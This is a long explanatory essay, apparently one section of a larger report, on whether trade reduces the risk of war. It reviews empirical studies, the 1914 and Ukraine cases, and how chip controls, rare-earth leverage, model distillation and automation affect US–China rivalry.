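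Martin and colleagues wanted to explain why the rapid growth of world trade had not made conflict rarer. In their model, and in the 2025 model of the United States and China based on it, talks can fail because of private information. The chance that a dispute turns violent is 1 − (L/V)², where V measures the amount of private information and L is the average loss from war. If L is larger than V, the two sides always settle.

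For two countries of similar size, the loss is approximately

L = σλ/(σ − 1) + t × b − (λ/(σ − 1) − u) × o.

Here λ is the share of output that the war destroys. The country spends a share b of its income on the rival's goods and a share o on goods from everywhere else. War raises the cost of trade with the rival by t and with other countries by u. The symbol σ measures how easily buyers can replace one country's goods with another's, and trade economists' estimates of it centre on about 8.

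The familiar argument is that trade with a rival gives a country more to lose from war. Trade with the rest of the world has the opposite effect. A war damages production in both countries, so each loses some of its own products and some of its rival's. A country that buys a lot from elsewhere is less exposed because those goods keep arriving. When rivals both open up to the rest of the world, each has less reason to make concessions, and their disputes become more dangerous.

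The table shows an invented example in which war destroys 14 percent of output and makes trade with the rival 50 percent more expensive. V is 18 percent.

| Income spent on the rival's goods | Income spent on other countries' goods | Rise in the cost of trade with other countries | Loss from war | Chance that a dispute turns violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 0% | 16.8% | 13% |
| 4% | 10% | 0% | 17.8% | 2% |
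| 2% | 30% | 0% | 16.4% | 17% |
| 2% | 30% | 10% | 19.4% | 0% |

In the last row, other countries make trade harder for both sides once the war starts, for example by imposing sanctions or refusing to insure ships. Trade with them then adds to the loss from war instead of reducing it. With these numbers, the effect reverses if war raises the cost of trade with other countries by more than 2 percent. Whether such trade makes war more likely therefore depends on how other countries are expected to respond.

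Between 1950 and 2000, countries in a dispute mostly kept trading with third countries as before. Their exports to those countries showed no clear change, and their imports from them fell by about 5 percent at most. *Come sail your ships around me* (2026), an article on shipping in wartime, similarly concludes that disrupting trade may deter war less while the world economy remains globalised.

Martin and colleagues then tested whether the two kinds of trade have opposite effects on conflict. They used trade from four years earlier, so that a new dispute could not have reduced it. They allowed for distance, past disputes, alliances, democracy and how similarly the two countries voted at the United Nations. Pairs of countries that traded more with each other had fewer disputes, and pairs that traded more with the rest of the world had more. Both effects were concentrated among countries close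 to each other.

For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, the average estimated chance of a dispute in 2000 was 4.46 percent. Returning their trade with each other to its 1970 level would have raised it to 4.81 percent, while returning only their trade with everyone else to that level would have lowered it to 3.41 percent. Doing both would have lowered it to 3.67 percent, so thirty years of globalisation had made disputes between near neighbours about a fifth more likely. The effects were extremely small for countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart.

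In the model, globalisation could make small wars more likely but a world war less likely. If two warring blocs included every country, neither would have outsiders to buy from, so growing trade would only give both sides more to lose.

The harmful effect of trade with outsiders held up in nearly all of Martin and colleagues' checks. The peaceful effect of trade between rivals barely passed the usual statistical tests in their preferred estimate, and it disappeared when they compared each pair of countries only with itself at other times. They attribute this weaker result to poor records of trade between enemies. But the same pattern would appear if friendly countries traded more and fought less, and trade itself made little difference.

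Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, repeated the test for 1976 to 2014. Using trade data from four years earlier, Ito found no reliable evidence of either effect. Martin and colleagues had also used tariff preferences for poor countries to isolate changes in trade unrelated to conflict. When Ito ran their program, a variable that should have been 0, 1 or 2 had values such as 5 and 8. After Ito corrected the error, the method produced no reliable result.

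Ito's method compares each pair of countries with itself over time and controls for anything that affected one of the countries in a given year, such as a recession or a change of government. By this method, trade between two democracies slightly reduced disputes. Doubling it lowered the yearly chance of a dispute by about 0.05 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 0.44 percent for all pairs. The effect was about a quarter as large for a democracy and an authoritarian state, and Ito found none for two authoritarian states.

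Ito's explanation is that voters can remove a government that starts a war with an important trading partner, whereas the Chinese Communist Party doesn't need to win elections. But the Party does worry about unrest, and a collapse in trade could cause a lot of it. The estimates can't show whether the difference is due to elections or to something else about democracies, such as the alliances many of them share.

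### Cheaper air freight as a test

To isolate the effect of trade on conflict, researchers need something that changes how much two countries trade but has no other link to conflict. *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the falling cost of air transport, with data on countries around the world from 1962 to 2014.

Long-range jets, and later dedicated cargo aircraft and hub airports, made flying goods much cheaper from the 1960s onwards. This helped trade most between countries that were close by air but far apart by sea. Lithuania and Iraq, for example, are about 14,000 kilometres apart by sea through the Suez Canal but less than 3,000 by air. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so cheaper flights changed little about their trade. Politics did not decide which pairs of countries gained most from aviation, so Feng and colleagues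 could compare conflict between pairs whose trade gained a lot with conflict between pairs whose trade gained little.

Christopher Meissner, one of the four economists, and Philip Luck of the Washington think tank CSIS summarise the results in CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*. Doubling the trade between two countries cut their chance of a military conflict by about 30 percent, and the conflicts that did occur were less intense. More trade also made governments less likely to see each other as threatening rivals, which suggests that trade affects relations long before anyone has to decide whether to fight.

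A second test used the opening of Soviet airspace, which began in 1985. For most of the Cold War, hardly any airline could fly over the Soviet Union, so flights between western Europe and East Asia went by way of Alaska or the Middle East. After the opening began, trade between the two regions rose sharply, and this again reduced conflict.

A 30 percent reduction in the risk of a dispute would matter much more for neighbours than for the average pair of countries. If it applied equally to all pairs, it would lower Martin and colleagues' average risk from 0.45 to about 0.32 percent a year, or one fewer dispute a year for every 740 pairs. For neighbours, it would lower the risk from 5 to 3.5 percent, or one fewer for every 67 pairs.

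The design works only if cheaper flights affected conflict solely by increasing trade, which may not be quite true. *The Importance of Business Travel for Trade*, a study of the same opening of Soviet airspace, suggests that trade rose because buyers and sellers could meet face to face. The same flights also carried students, tourists and diplomats. If such contact makes countries friendlier by itself, the 30 percent includes some of that effect, and a government trying to keep the peace would have to worry about visa bans as well as tariffs.

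Some evidence for an effect of trade doesn't depend on flights. *International Friends and Enemies*, by Kleinman, Liu and Redding, found that countries moved closer politically to the partners they depended on economically, both when air travel became cheaper and when China entered the world economy. However, the paper measured political alignment, which isn't the same as peace.

The result also depends on the assumption that the countries that gained most from aviation were not becoming more peaceful for other reasons. The effects were largest in East and Southeast Asia, with China, South Korea, Thailand, Myanmar and the Philippines at the top. Trade there grew very quickly, but other things may also have reduced conflict. The Vietnam War ended in 1975, China turned from spreading revolution to economic reform, and American alliances protected several of the region's governments. These explanations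 would be much less plausible if the result held without East Asia.

The opening of Soviet airspace raises a similar problem. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and relations between East and West soon improved, which could have both calmed disputes and opened the airspace. This is less of a problem for pairs such as France and Japan, which were on the same side in the Cold War. But France and Japan were unlikely to fight anyway, so we learn little from them about what prevents war.

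Aviation could also have made trade seem to prevent less conflict than it does. Long-range jets made it easier to bomb distant countries or send troops to them. If this caused extra conflict between the same pairs of countries, the true effect of trade would be larger than 30 percent.

Aircraft mostly carry light, valuable goods such as electronics, so the estimate is a better guide to trade in phones and computer parts than to trade in gas or soybeans, which travel by pipeline or ship. It also comes from a period when most trade was growing. If the effect were the same in reverse, halving trade would raise the risk of conflict by about 43 percent. But deliberately cutting trade also shows hostility, unlike a gradual change in freight costs, so a trade war that halved trade might raise the risk by more than that.

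Luck and Meissner conclude that broad decoupling makes conflict more likely on average, although they accept that narrow measures to reduce dependence on a single supplier can be sensible. Their evidence that broad decoupling raises the risk of conflict is the best so far, because geography determined which countries got the extra trade and two different changes in air transport led to the same result.

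### The war of 1914

The First World War is the most common counterexample to the claim that trade prevents war. Britain was Germany's largest customer, yet the two went to war after decades of growing trade.

A single war can't disprove the claim that trade lowers the risk of war. Suppose trade had cut the yearly chance of a general European war by 30 percent, from 2 percent to 1.4 percent. The chance of at least one such war in forty years would have fallen from 55 to 43 percent, so a war would still have been quite likely. But the outbreak of war in 1914 would be strong evidence against the view that trade made such a war nearly impossible.

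Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu argue in *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012) that the First World War actually supports the case that trade discourages war. The war began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, in a part of Europe with weak economic ties, and spread through alliances. For decades, the more closely linked powers of western Europe had settled their crises without fighting each other, including the one over Morocco in 1911, while crises in eastern Europe often led to violence. Gartzke and Lupu add that France, Britain and Germany tried to make their alliances more credible by giving their eastern partners firmer promises, which left decisions about war to governments with less to lose from it.

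Relations between Austria-Hungary and Serbia fit Martin and colleagues' argument well, because Serbia had shifted its trade from its rival to other countries before the war. Serbia sold most of its exports to Austria-Hungary until 1906, when the empire closed its border to Serbian livestock in a dispute known as the Pig War. Serbia then found other buyers, and by 1914 it had much less trade to lose from defying its neighbour.

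The argument is weaker for Germany and Russia. Germany was by far Russia's largest trading partner, and German farmers relied on Russian animal feed. Yet Germany encouraged Austria-Hungary to act against Serbia in July 1914, so it was not simply drawn into the war by a less connected ally, and it declared war on Russia on 1 August. As an earlier section explained, many German leaders feared that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat, and this fear outweighed their fear of losing trade.

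In *The Achilles' Heel of Liberal IR Theory?* (2007), Patrick McDonald and Kevin Sweeney question whether the period before 1914 was as liberal as it looks. They point out that trade grew largely because railways and steamships cut the cost of transport, while many governments, including Germany, France and Russia, were raising tariffs. They found that countries with higher tariffs in the half-century before the war were more likely to get into military disputes. On this view, peace comes from the political weakness of groups that want protection from foreign competition, and a large volume of trade doesn't guarantee it.

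This is hard to reconcile with the evidence from aviation, where cheaper transport increased trade and conflict fell. If McDonald and Sweeney are right that cheap transport brought no peace before 1914, something about trade must have changed by the 1960s. One possibility is that countries had started to trade parts and machinery that they could not easily replace, while in 1914 they traded more grain, coal and cloth. Another is that governments after 1945 lowered tariffs while transport costs fell, so both changes encouraged trade.

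### Russian gas and the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a harder blow to those who believed that trade prevents war, because many of them had based policy on that belief. German governments had long hoped that buying Russian gas would make Russia a more predictable neighbour. In 2021 Russia supplied about 45 percent of the European Union's gas imports.

However, Russia's gas trade was with Europe, while its war was with Ukraine. In *Can sanctions deter wars?*, Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026) apply their model of trade and diplomacy to Russia and Ukraine. They estimate what a war would have cost each country in each year from 1995 to 2021, using the actual war as a guide. Because the fighting was on Ukrainian land, Russia had little to lose. The economic damage equaled only 0.2 percent of its national income, compared with about 31 percent of Ukraine's.

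Ukraine also came to have less to lose from a break with Russia. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine halved its imports from Russia and bought more from the European Union. This shift would have reduced its losses in a war by nearly 2 percent of its consumption. In the model, the shift also raised the chance of a full-scale war by more than 5 percentage points, to about 6 percent in 2021.

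The model gave peace a 94 percent chance just before the war broke out, so it did not successfully predict the war. Its figures also depend on the assumption that peace was certain in 1995, soon after Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders in return for Ukraine giving up its nuclear weapons. Most importantly, Ukraine stopped buying from Russia because Russia had already attacked it, which is a problem of reverse causation. The same Russian ambitions could have caused both the fall in trade and the invasion.

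Europe could have used its trade with Russia as a deterrent by threatening to end it if Russia invaded. Mayer and his coauthors estimate what would have happened if Western countries had threatened Russia with sanctions in 2021 and Russia had believed them.

| Sanctions on Russia if it invaded | Chance of peace in 2021 |
|---|---|
| None beyond those already in force | 94% |
| The sanctions that Western countries adopted in 2022 | 97.5% |
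| The broader sanctions in force by 2024 | Nearly 100% |

Sanctions that applied whether or not Russia invaded would have made peace slightly less likely, because there would have been less trade left to lose by invading. For the same reason, the sanctions that followed the annexation of Crimea did little to restrain Russia.

The Group of Seven rich democracies did warn Russia in December 2021 that an invasion would bring "massive consequences and severe cost". Vladimir Putin may not have believed them, since their response in 2014 had been mild. He may have expected to take Kyiv within days, before the sanctions could do much damage. Or he may have cared more about Ukraine than about the money. The model's result depends on the threat being believed, and it doesn't show that Western governments could have made a credible one.

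Europe's dependence on Russian gas made a threat to stop trading with Russia harder to believe. Cutting off the gas before a winter would have hurt European households immediately, while Russia earned more from oil, which it could sell elsewhere, and India and China later bought much of the oil that Europe refused. Trade that was supposed to restrain Russia may have done more to convince its leaders that Europe would not dare to respond. Luck and Meissner accept that Europe's reliance on Russian gas was a dangerous weakness, although they think that trade reduces conflict on average.

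### From the average pair to two nuclear powers

The capitals of the United States and China are roughly 11,000 kilometres apart, and Martin and colleagues estimate that trade hardly affected the risk of conflict at such distances. Their estimates mostly reflect local border disputes, however. The United States and China could fight over Taiwan despite the distance, and their ships and aircraft meet regularly near the Chinese coast, so in this respect they may resemble neighbours more than most distant countries do.

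Most of the conflicts in the data are also much smaller than the war that people fear. In Martin and colleagues' preferred sample, only 11 percent of the disputes were wars. The rest were displays or limited uses of force, such as border clashes and blockades. Trade might help prevent such incidents between American and Chinese forces, which would be useful because a collision at sea could start a larger conflict. But the data don't show that leaders who were ready for a major war over Taiwan would hold back for the sake of trade.

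Nuclear weapons might deter war enough that trade adds little, unless leaders think they could keep a war limited. The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little and never fought each other openly.

The few cases of fighting between nuclear powers have all involved neighbours. The Soviet Union and China fought on their border in 1969, after their trade had collapsed, and India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and 2025 while trading little. But India and China traded heavily in 2020, when a clash in the Himalayas killed at least twenty Indian soldiers. Neither side used guns, and trade kept growing afterwards. Trade may have helped to contain the clash, but fear of escalation and a long-standing agreement not to fire near the border may have helped too.

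China's relations with the Philippines also raise doubts about applying the average to recent years. In Feng and colleagues' estimates, the Philippines was among the countries where trade reduced the risk of conflict most, but the data end in 2014. Since then, the Chinese coastguard has repeatedly used water cannon against Philippine boats near disputed reefs, although China is the Philippines' largest trading partner.

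The difference between the studies matters a great deal for rivals like the United States and China. Suppose their risk of war is 0.5 percent a year, or 9.5 percent over twenty years, and they halve their trade. If Feng and colleagues' average effect applied, the annual risk would rise to about 0.71 percent and the twenty-year risk to 13.3 percent. If the effect were only a quarter as strong, as Ito's results suggest it might be between a democracy and an authoritarian state, the twenty-year risk would rise only to 10.4 percent. There have been too few rival nuclear powers to determine statistically which figure is closer to the truth.

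## Is AI tying the United States and China together or pulling them apart?

Trade in goods between the United States and China fell 29 percent in 2025, to $415 billion, according to the Census Bureau's *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, Annual Revision* (2026). American imports from China fell from $440 billion to $309 billion, and exports to China fell from $143 billion to $106 billion. If the average effect that Feng and colleagues found applies here, a fall of this size raises the yearly risk of conflict by about a fifth.

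Tariffs explain most of the fall, but AI has affected the relationship in other ways. American companies have bought enormous amounts of AI equipment, mostly from places other than China. The two governments' sharpest disputes are now over the chips that AI runs on and the minerals used in electronics and weapons.

### Where the trade went

The table shows American imports in billions of dollars. The Census Bureau counts computers, chips, telecommunications equipment, aircraft and some medicines as advanced technology.

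| Imports from | All goods, 2023 | All goods, 2025 | Advanced technology, 2023 | Advanced technology, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 427 | 309 | 119 | 62 |
| Taiwan | 88 | 201 | 51 | 163 |
| Mexico | 473 | 534 | 76 | 150 |
| Thailand | 56 | 91 | 23 | 48 |

In the last three months of 2025, Americans bought $67 billion of goods from Taiwan, which has 23 million people, and $61 billion from China. Much of the shift towards Taiwan came from equipment for datacentres. American imports of computers rose by $101 billion in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, December and Annual 2025* (2026). Michael Waugh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that trade in AI-related goods grew 73 percent from 2023 to 2025, while trade in other goods grew 3 percent. UA.News' *US goods imports hit record $365.3 billion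 in October* (2026) reports that the United States taxes AI-related goods lightly. In September 2026 the average tariff was 2.4 percent on AI-related imports and 9.3 percent on the rest.

AI has therefore made the American economy rely more on foreign suppliers, but most of them are on good terms with Washington. This fits a longer trend that Georgiadis, Khalil and colleagues describe in *Geoeconomics and trade*. They sort countries into an American-leaning and a Chinese-leaning bloc by how they vote at the United Nations. Since about 2011, trade within the blocs has kept pace with output, while trade between them has shrunk relative to it. They argue that ordinary explanations, such as fewer remaining gains from specialisation, would have reduced trade within the blocs too.

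If Martin and colleagues are right about trade with third countries, the trend is worrying, because a country with many other suppliers has less to lose by fighting a rival. China has also found other buyers, and its total exports grew in 2025 even though its sales to Americans fell sharply.

However, the official figures overstate the separation. Some goods Americans now buy from Vietnam, Mexico and Thailand contain Chinese parts. Services trade, which includes Chinese students' fees at American universities, grew slightly in 2025, to about $80 billion. With services included, the United States imported $332 billion from China and exported $164 billion to it, according to USAFacts' *What is the value of US trade*.

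Trade has also stopped falling. Official data in FRED's *U.S. Exports of Goods by F.A.S. Basis to Mainland China* (2026) show that American goods exports to China averaged $9.3 billion a month from May to September 2026, up from $8.8 billion a month in 2025. Imports of goods and services from China were $78 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 6 percent more than in the first, according to TrendForce's *United States* (2026).

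Political hostility has its own effect on trade. Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026), in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, measured hostility month by month with GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports worldwide. They separated fighting, military threats, hostility over sanctions and trade, and ordinary diplomatic quarrels. Fighting and hostility over sanctions and trade both reduced trade considerably. Diplomatic quarrels made up most of the hostility but had no effect. Retaliation added to the losses over several months.

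Aizenman and colleagues estimate that worsening relations over the past decade have put about $334 billion of trade at risk worldwide, half of it between the United States and China. Goods trade between the two countries fell by almost exactly that half, $167 billion, in 2025 alone. The match is a coincidence, since the estimate comes from a model of ten years of hostility and the 2025 drop came mostly from one year of tariffs, but it suggests that the estimate is not wildly high.

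Their data also show governments replacing military confrontation with economic pressure. In their trade-weighted measure, the share of hostility that involved sanctions nearly doubled over the decade. This shift would be encouraging if, as Gartzke and colleagues argue, economic pressure substitutes for fighting, but it also reduces trade that might restrain governments later.

### Chips from Taiwan

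The supply chain for the most advanced AI chips spans several countries. Companies such as Nvidia design them in the United States. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. Factories in Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere then put the chips into servers for datacentres.

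The United States can stop a Taiwanese factory from selling to a Chinese customer because the factory relies on American tools and software. Under American rules, foreign companies that use this technology need permission to sell certain chips to China. This control is a clear example of weaponised interdependence, since everyone who makes advanced chips needs the same few suppliers.

The Biden administration imposed these controls in October 2022 and tightened them in 2023 and 2024. The second Trump administration has changed direction several times. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, then allowed them again a few months later. It later agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200.

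In November 2026 the administration tried to close a gap in the controls that had let Chinese companies rent time in foreign datacentres on advanced chips they couldn't buy. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from such rentals and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. If the United States could stop both, China would lose about two-fifths of the forecast total. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that the effect of the new rules will depend on how thoroughly the United States enforces them.

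Policy still depends on a few people. In the same month, Trump helped Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of strict chip controls, return as Nvidia's chief executive.

### Minerals from China

China can also withhold things that Americans need. Rare earths are seventeen metals, several of which go into powerful magnets for electric motors, missiles and aircraft. The ores are fairly common, but separating the metals is difficult and polluting, and China does about nine-tenths of the world's refining. It has similar control over some other minerals used in chips and weapons. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) and The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026) describe how Beijing has used its controls on these exports.

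| When | The United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Widened its chip controls | Banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent | Raised its own tariffs to 125 percent and restricted exports of seven rare earths |
| May 2025 | Cut the tariff to 30 percent after talks in Geneva | Cut its tariff to 10 percent |
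| Autumn 2025, before the leaders met | Extended its blacklist to companies' subsidiaries, then threatened another 100 percent tariff | Restricted five more rare earths, and foreign producers that use Chinese materials |
| After the leaders met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 | Halved one tariff and paused the wider blacklist | Suspended the newer restrictions for about a year |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese use of foreign datacentres and proposed a new 20 percent tariff | Kept the mineral ban on hold until 27 January 2027 |

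China's rare-earth export controls quickly disrupted production at Ford, which stopped making cars at a Chicago factory for a week in May 2025 because it lacked magnets. China's October 2025 restrictions resembled America's chip rules, since they covered goods that foreign producers made in other countries with Chinese materials.

China would be much harder to replace as a supplier of some minerals than of others. According to The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony. To replace China's output, other producers would have to make a hundred times as much gallium as they do now, five times as much graphite and about one and a half times as much antimony. Gallium hardly shows up in trade statistics, so the $415 billion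 total is a poor measure of which country could hurt the other more.

China can also refuse to buy. Its importers avoided American soybeans for several months in 2025, and American exports of oil seeds to all countries fell from $27 billion to $18 billion that year. Under the Busan deal, China was to buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans that season and at least 25 million tonnes a year for the next three years, according to the Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025).

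### Why the truce may hold, and why both sides want to escape it

Ian Bremmer, who heads the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argues that these mutual chokepoints can preserve the truce. For example, if each government would gain 3 by cutting off the other's supplies and slowing its rival, but lose 10 when the other retaliated, neither would start.

Events in November 2026 fit this argument fairly well. China said that the new datacentre rules broke the understandings between the two leaders. It could have retaliated by doing nothing, because its suspension of the mineral ban was about to expire. Instead it extended the suspension by two months, and shortly afterwards a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing aircraft.

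There are other explanations. Xi may want quiet relations with Washington until the Communist Party congress in 2027. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said that Beijing was being patient while the United States decided what to do, and that China still had many options. China's hold on minerals also did not deter Washington from issuing the chip rules days before a summit or proposing new tariffs soon after it.

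The truce covers less than it seems to. The suspension restores Chinese mineral exports to American civilian buyers, but a separate ban on sales to the American military remains, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America. In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to reduce tariffs on $60 billion of goods. The Russian-language outlet Minval Politika reports that China's list includes foie gras, rabbit wool and camels, and that the American list includes fish hooks and electric razors. No government would back down in a crisis to keep trading such goods.

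The United States and China are each trying to depend less on the other. China requires new chip factories to use at least 50 percent domestic equipment, and new datacentres that receive state money to use only Chinese AI chips. In 2025 the US Defense Department became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for its rare earths. Without that guarantee, Chinese producers could drive a new competitor out of business by selling cheaply for a year or two.

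Ending dependence on a rival's exports takes a long time. China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan during a dispute in 2010, and Japan responded by financing an Australian supplier. More than a decade later, Japan still bought about 60 percent of its rare earths from China, down from about 90 percent. In January 2026, China began restricting sales of the heavier rare earths to Japanese companies.

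In the example above, the truce becomes fragile once one side is close to ending its dependence on the other. If it builds enough mines or chip factories to reduce its loss from retaliation from 10 to 2, it gains by cutting the other off. The other side can see this coming and may use its own leverage before it disappears. The logic is the same as in preventive war, but with export licences in place of military force.

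Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, told a World Economic Forum meeting in June 2026 that high-level diplomacy had not removed the "looming dangers" posed by tariffs, technology disputes and limits on investment, as Cao reports in *‘Looming dangers’ under China-US ties* (2026).

### What chip controls do to the risk of war

Supporters of the chip controls want to slow China's use of AI in war. If AI makes a lead in weapons more decisive, delaying a rival by even a year or two could matter a great deal.

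But the controls may also reduce what China would lose in a war over Taiwan, which would probably destroy TSMC's factories or cut them off from their suppliers. A country that already can't buy the best chips loses less when the factories stop. The invented figures below show the percentage of its consumption each country would lose in a war.

| Situation | Cost to China | Cost to the United States | Total |
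|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries buy the best Taiwanese chips | 17 | 17 | 34 |
| The United States cuts China off from them | 15 | 17 | 32 |
| The American economy also comes to rely more on them | 15 | 19 | 34 |
| The United States then builds enough chip factories of its own | 15 | 15 | 30 |

In the model of Mayer and colleagues, peace is more likely the more the two countries would lose in total from a war, and the country with more to lose makes concessions worth half the difference between their losses. Cutting China off makes war more likely and weakens America's bargaining position. The AI boom raises the total loss again, but the United States then has to concede twice as much as before. Once the United States has its own factories, it no longer has to concede anything, but war is more likely than in any other row of the table.

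The United States is moving slowly towards the last row. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona with American subsidies, but Americans still buy more from Taiwan every year. An American president who wants more bargaining power over Taiwan will welcome the new factories. Taiwan may not, because many people there think the world's need for its chips protects them.

The table leaves out that the United States and China would also be fighting over the factories themselves. The more Americans depend on Taiwanese chips, the more they would lose if Beijing controlled the island. That gives them more reason to defend it, but also more reason to fear a battle that would destroy the factories. It is hard to predict which motive would be stronger, and Beijing might misjudge it.

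China would still lose a lot by invading Taiwan. The controls cover only the most advanced chips, and Chinese factories buy huge numbers of ordinary ones from Taiwan for phones, cars and appliances. Foreign sanctions could cost China more than the lost chips would.

Another objection to the controls comes from Copeland's theory that leaders become more dangerous when they expect to lose vital trade. The Hungarian news site Infostart (2026) applies this theory to chip controls. Washington restricts chips because it fears China's military, and Beijing concludes that it can't count on American technology in future. According to Infostart, Clayton and colleagues found that Chinese companies responded to the restrictions partly by spending more on their own research. The controls may therefore slow China now but help it become independent later.

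The American oil embargo on Japan in 1941 is the obvious warning that an embargo can lead to war, but chips differ from oil. Japan was running out of time because its navy was burning oil it couldn't replace. Chips keep working for years after a country stops buying new ones, and China can make less advanced ones itself, so its leaders face a growing disadvantage but no deadline for acting. Japan could also hope to capture the oilfields it needed, whereas China couldn't expect to keep captured Taiwanese chip factories running. The chip embargo gives Beijing a reason for resentment and heavy spending, but a much weaker reason to invade than Japan had.

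Opponents such as Huang want to sell more chips to China, partly because Chinese developers who build on American technology will go on needing it. China would then have something to lose, which the United States could threaten to take away. This works only if Beijing allows the dependence to grow, and its rules for state-funded datacentres suggest that it won't. American policy has also changed so often that no sensible Chinese company would rely on it. A permanent rule, even a fairly strict one, might improve trade expectations more than generous rules that could be reversed after the next election.

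### Ideas that cross the border

Knowledge still passes fairly freely between the two countries. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) of many of their AI models. Anyone can download the weights and run or adapt the models for free. American firms do this, so they gain from Chinese research much as farmers everywhere gained from German chemistry.

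Knowledge also spreads without permission through distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions, records the answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. This costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. In September 2026, The Next Web reported, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale".

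Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing systems. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it in July talks as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one reason among several. Outsiders can't easily tell how much it has contributed, because a model that has learned from another's answers may look much like one that has learned from good textbooks.

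Trade in goods can restrain a government because a war would stop the trade. Copying ideas can make two rivals richer without giving either a reason to keep the peace, because each country keeps what it has already copied. The United States can't take back the abilities that a Chinese model has learned from American models, and China can't withdraw a model that Americans have downloaded.

Copying could still make war less likely. Even if AI speeds up its own development, a follower that can copy the leader may stay close behind and so have less reason to attack. But copying also stops the leader from keeping a military advantage, and its companies earn less from research that others can imitate. An American company that expects Chinese competitors to distil its next model may spend less on building it, or keep it secret.

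### Automation and the gains from trade

Beyond the special cases of chips and minerals, AI could affect how much countries gain from trading ordinary goods and services. In simulations from the World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2025*, AI raises world trade by 34 to 37 percent and world output by 12 to 13 percent by 2040. Trade would be about a fifth larger relative to output than without AI. AI does this mainly by raising productivity and by lowering trading costs, since it can translate contracts, plan shipments and help small firms deal with customs.

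These are averages for the whole world, and they assume that governments mostly allow the trade. An American importer may find it easier than ever to order from a Chinese factory but still face a 20 percent tariff.

Sceptics expect automation to remove one of the main reasons for trade, lower wages in some countries. Suppose a piece of furniture takes ten hours to make, and an hour's work costs $30 in the United States and $8 in China. Buying it from China saves $220 in wages, or $160 after paying $60 for shipping and tariffs. If robots reduce the work to two hours, the wage saving falls to $44, which no longer covers the $60, and the American factory is cheaper by $16.

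Wages aren't the only difference between the two countries. If Chinese factories can also run the robots for $20 less per item, because electricity and spare parts cost less there, the Chinese product is cheaper again, by $4. Something similar happened to Adidas, which built highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States, closed them after a few years, and moved some of the technology to its suppliers in Asia. *Robots, Tasks and Trade*, by the World Bank economists Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers, found that in rich countries, industries that adopted more robots bought more from poorer countries. Robots lowered their costs, so they produced more and needed more parts.

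That evidence comes from robots that do narrow tasks, and AI that could run a whole factory might have a different effect. The furniture example also shows why trade volume can mislead. Americans might buy as much Chinese furniture as before but save only $4 on each purchase instead of $160. Trade statistics would hardly change, even though the cost of losing the trade would almost disappear.

How countries share the gains matters too. Trade with China made the United States as a whole richer, but it cost many factory workers their jobs. CNA (2026) describes how their anger helped turn American politics towards protectionism and rivalry. Americans could react similarly to cheap goods from automated Chinese factories, and the political damage could be worse if AI were also replacing American workers.

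If AI makes most goods easy to produce anywhere, rivals would depend on each other mainly for things that intelligence can't quickly replace, such as ores, refineries and the few factories that make the best chips. The United States and China would then have less to lose from a general break in trade, but each could still seriously harm the other by withholding a few supplies. AI might weaken that threat too by helping researchers design strong magnets that need no rare earths, although someone would still have to build the factories to make them.

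## Could AI shift power too fast for rivals to keep a bargain?

A government has reason to start a preventive war only if it expects a large shift in power before the two sides can agree on new terms. In the earlier example, the declining state fought when it expected its chance of winning to fall from 70 percent to less than 40 percent within a year. For AI to cause such a fall, one country would need a growing lead and a quick way to turn it into military or economic power. The other country would also have to doubt any promise its rival made about how it would use that power.

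### How far behind China is

Most estimates measure the gap between American and Chinese AI by how long ago the best American models could do what the best Chinese models can do now. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that took the top score came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

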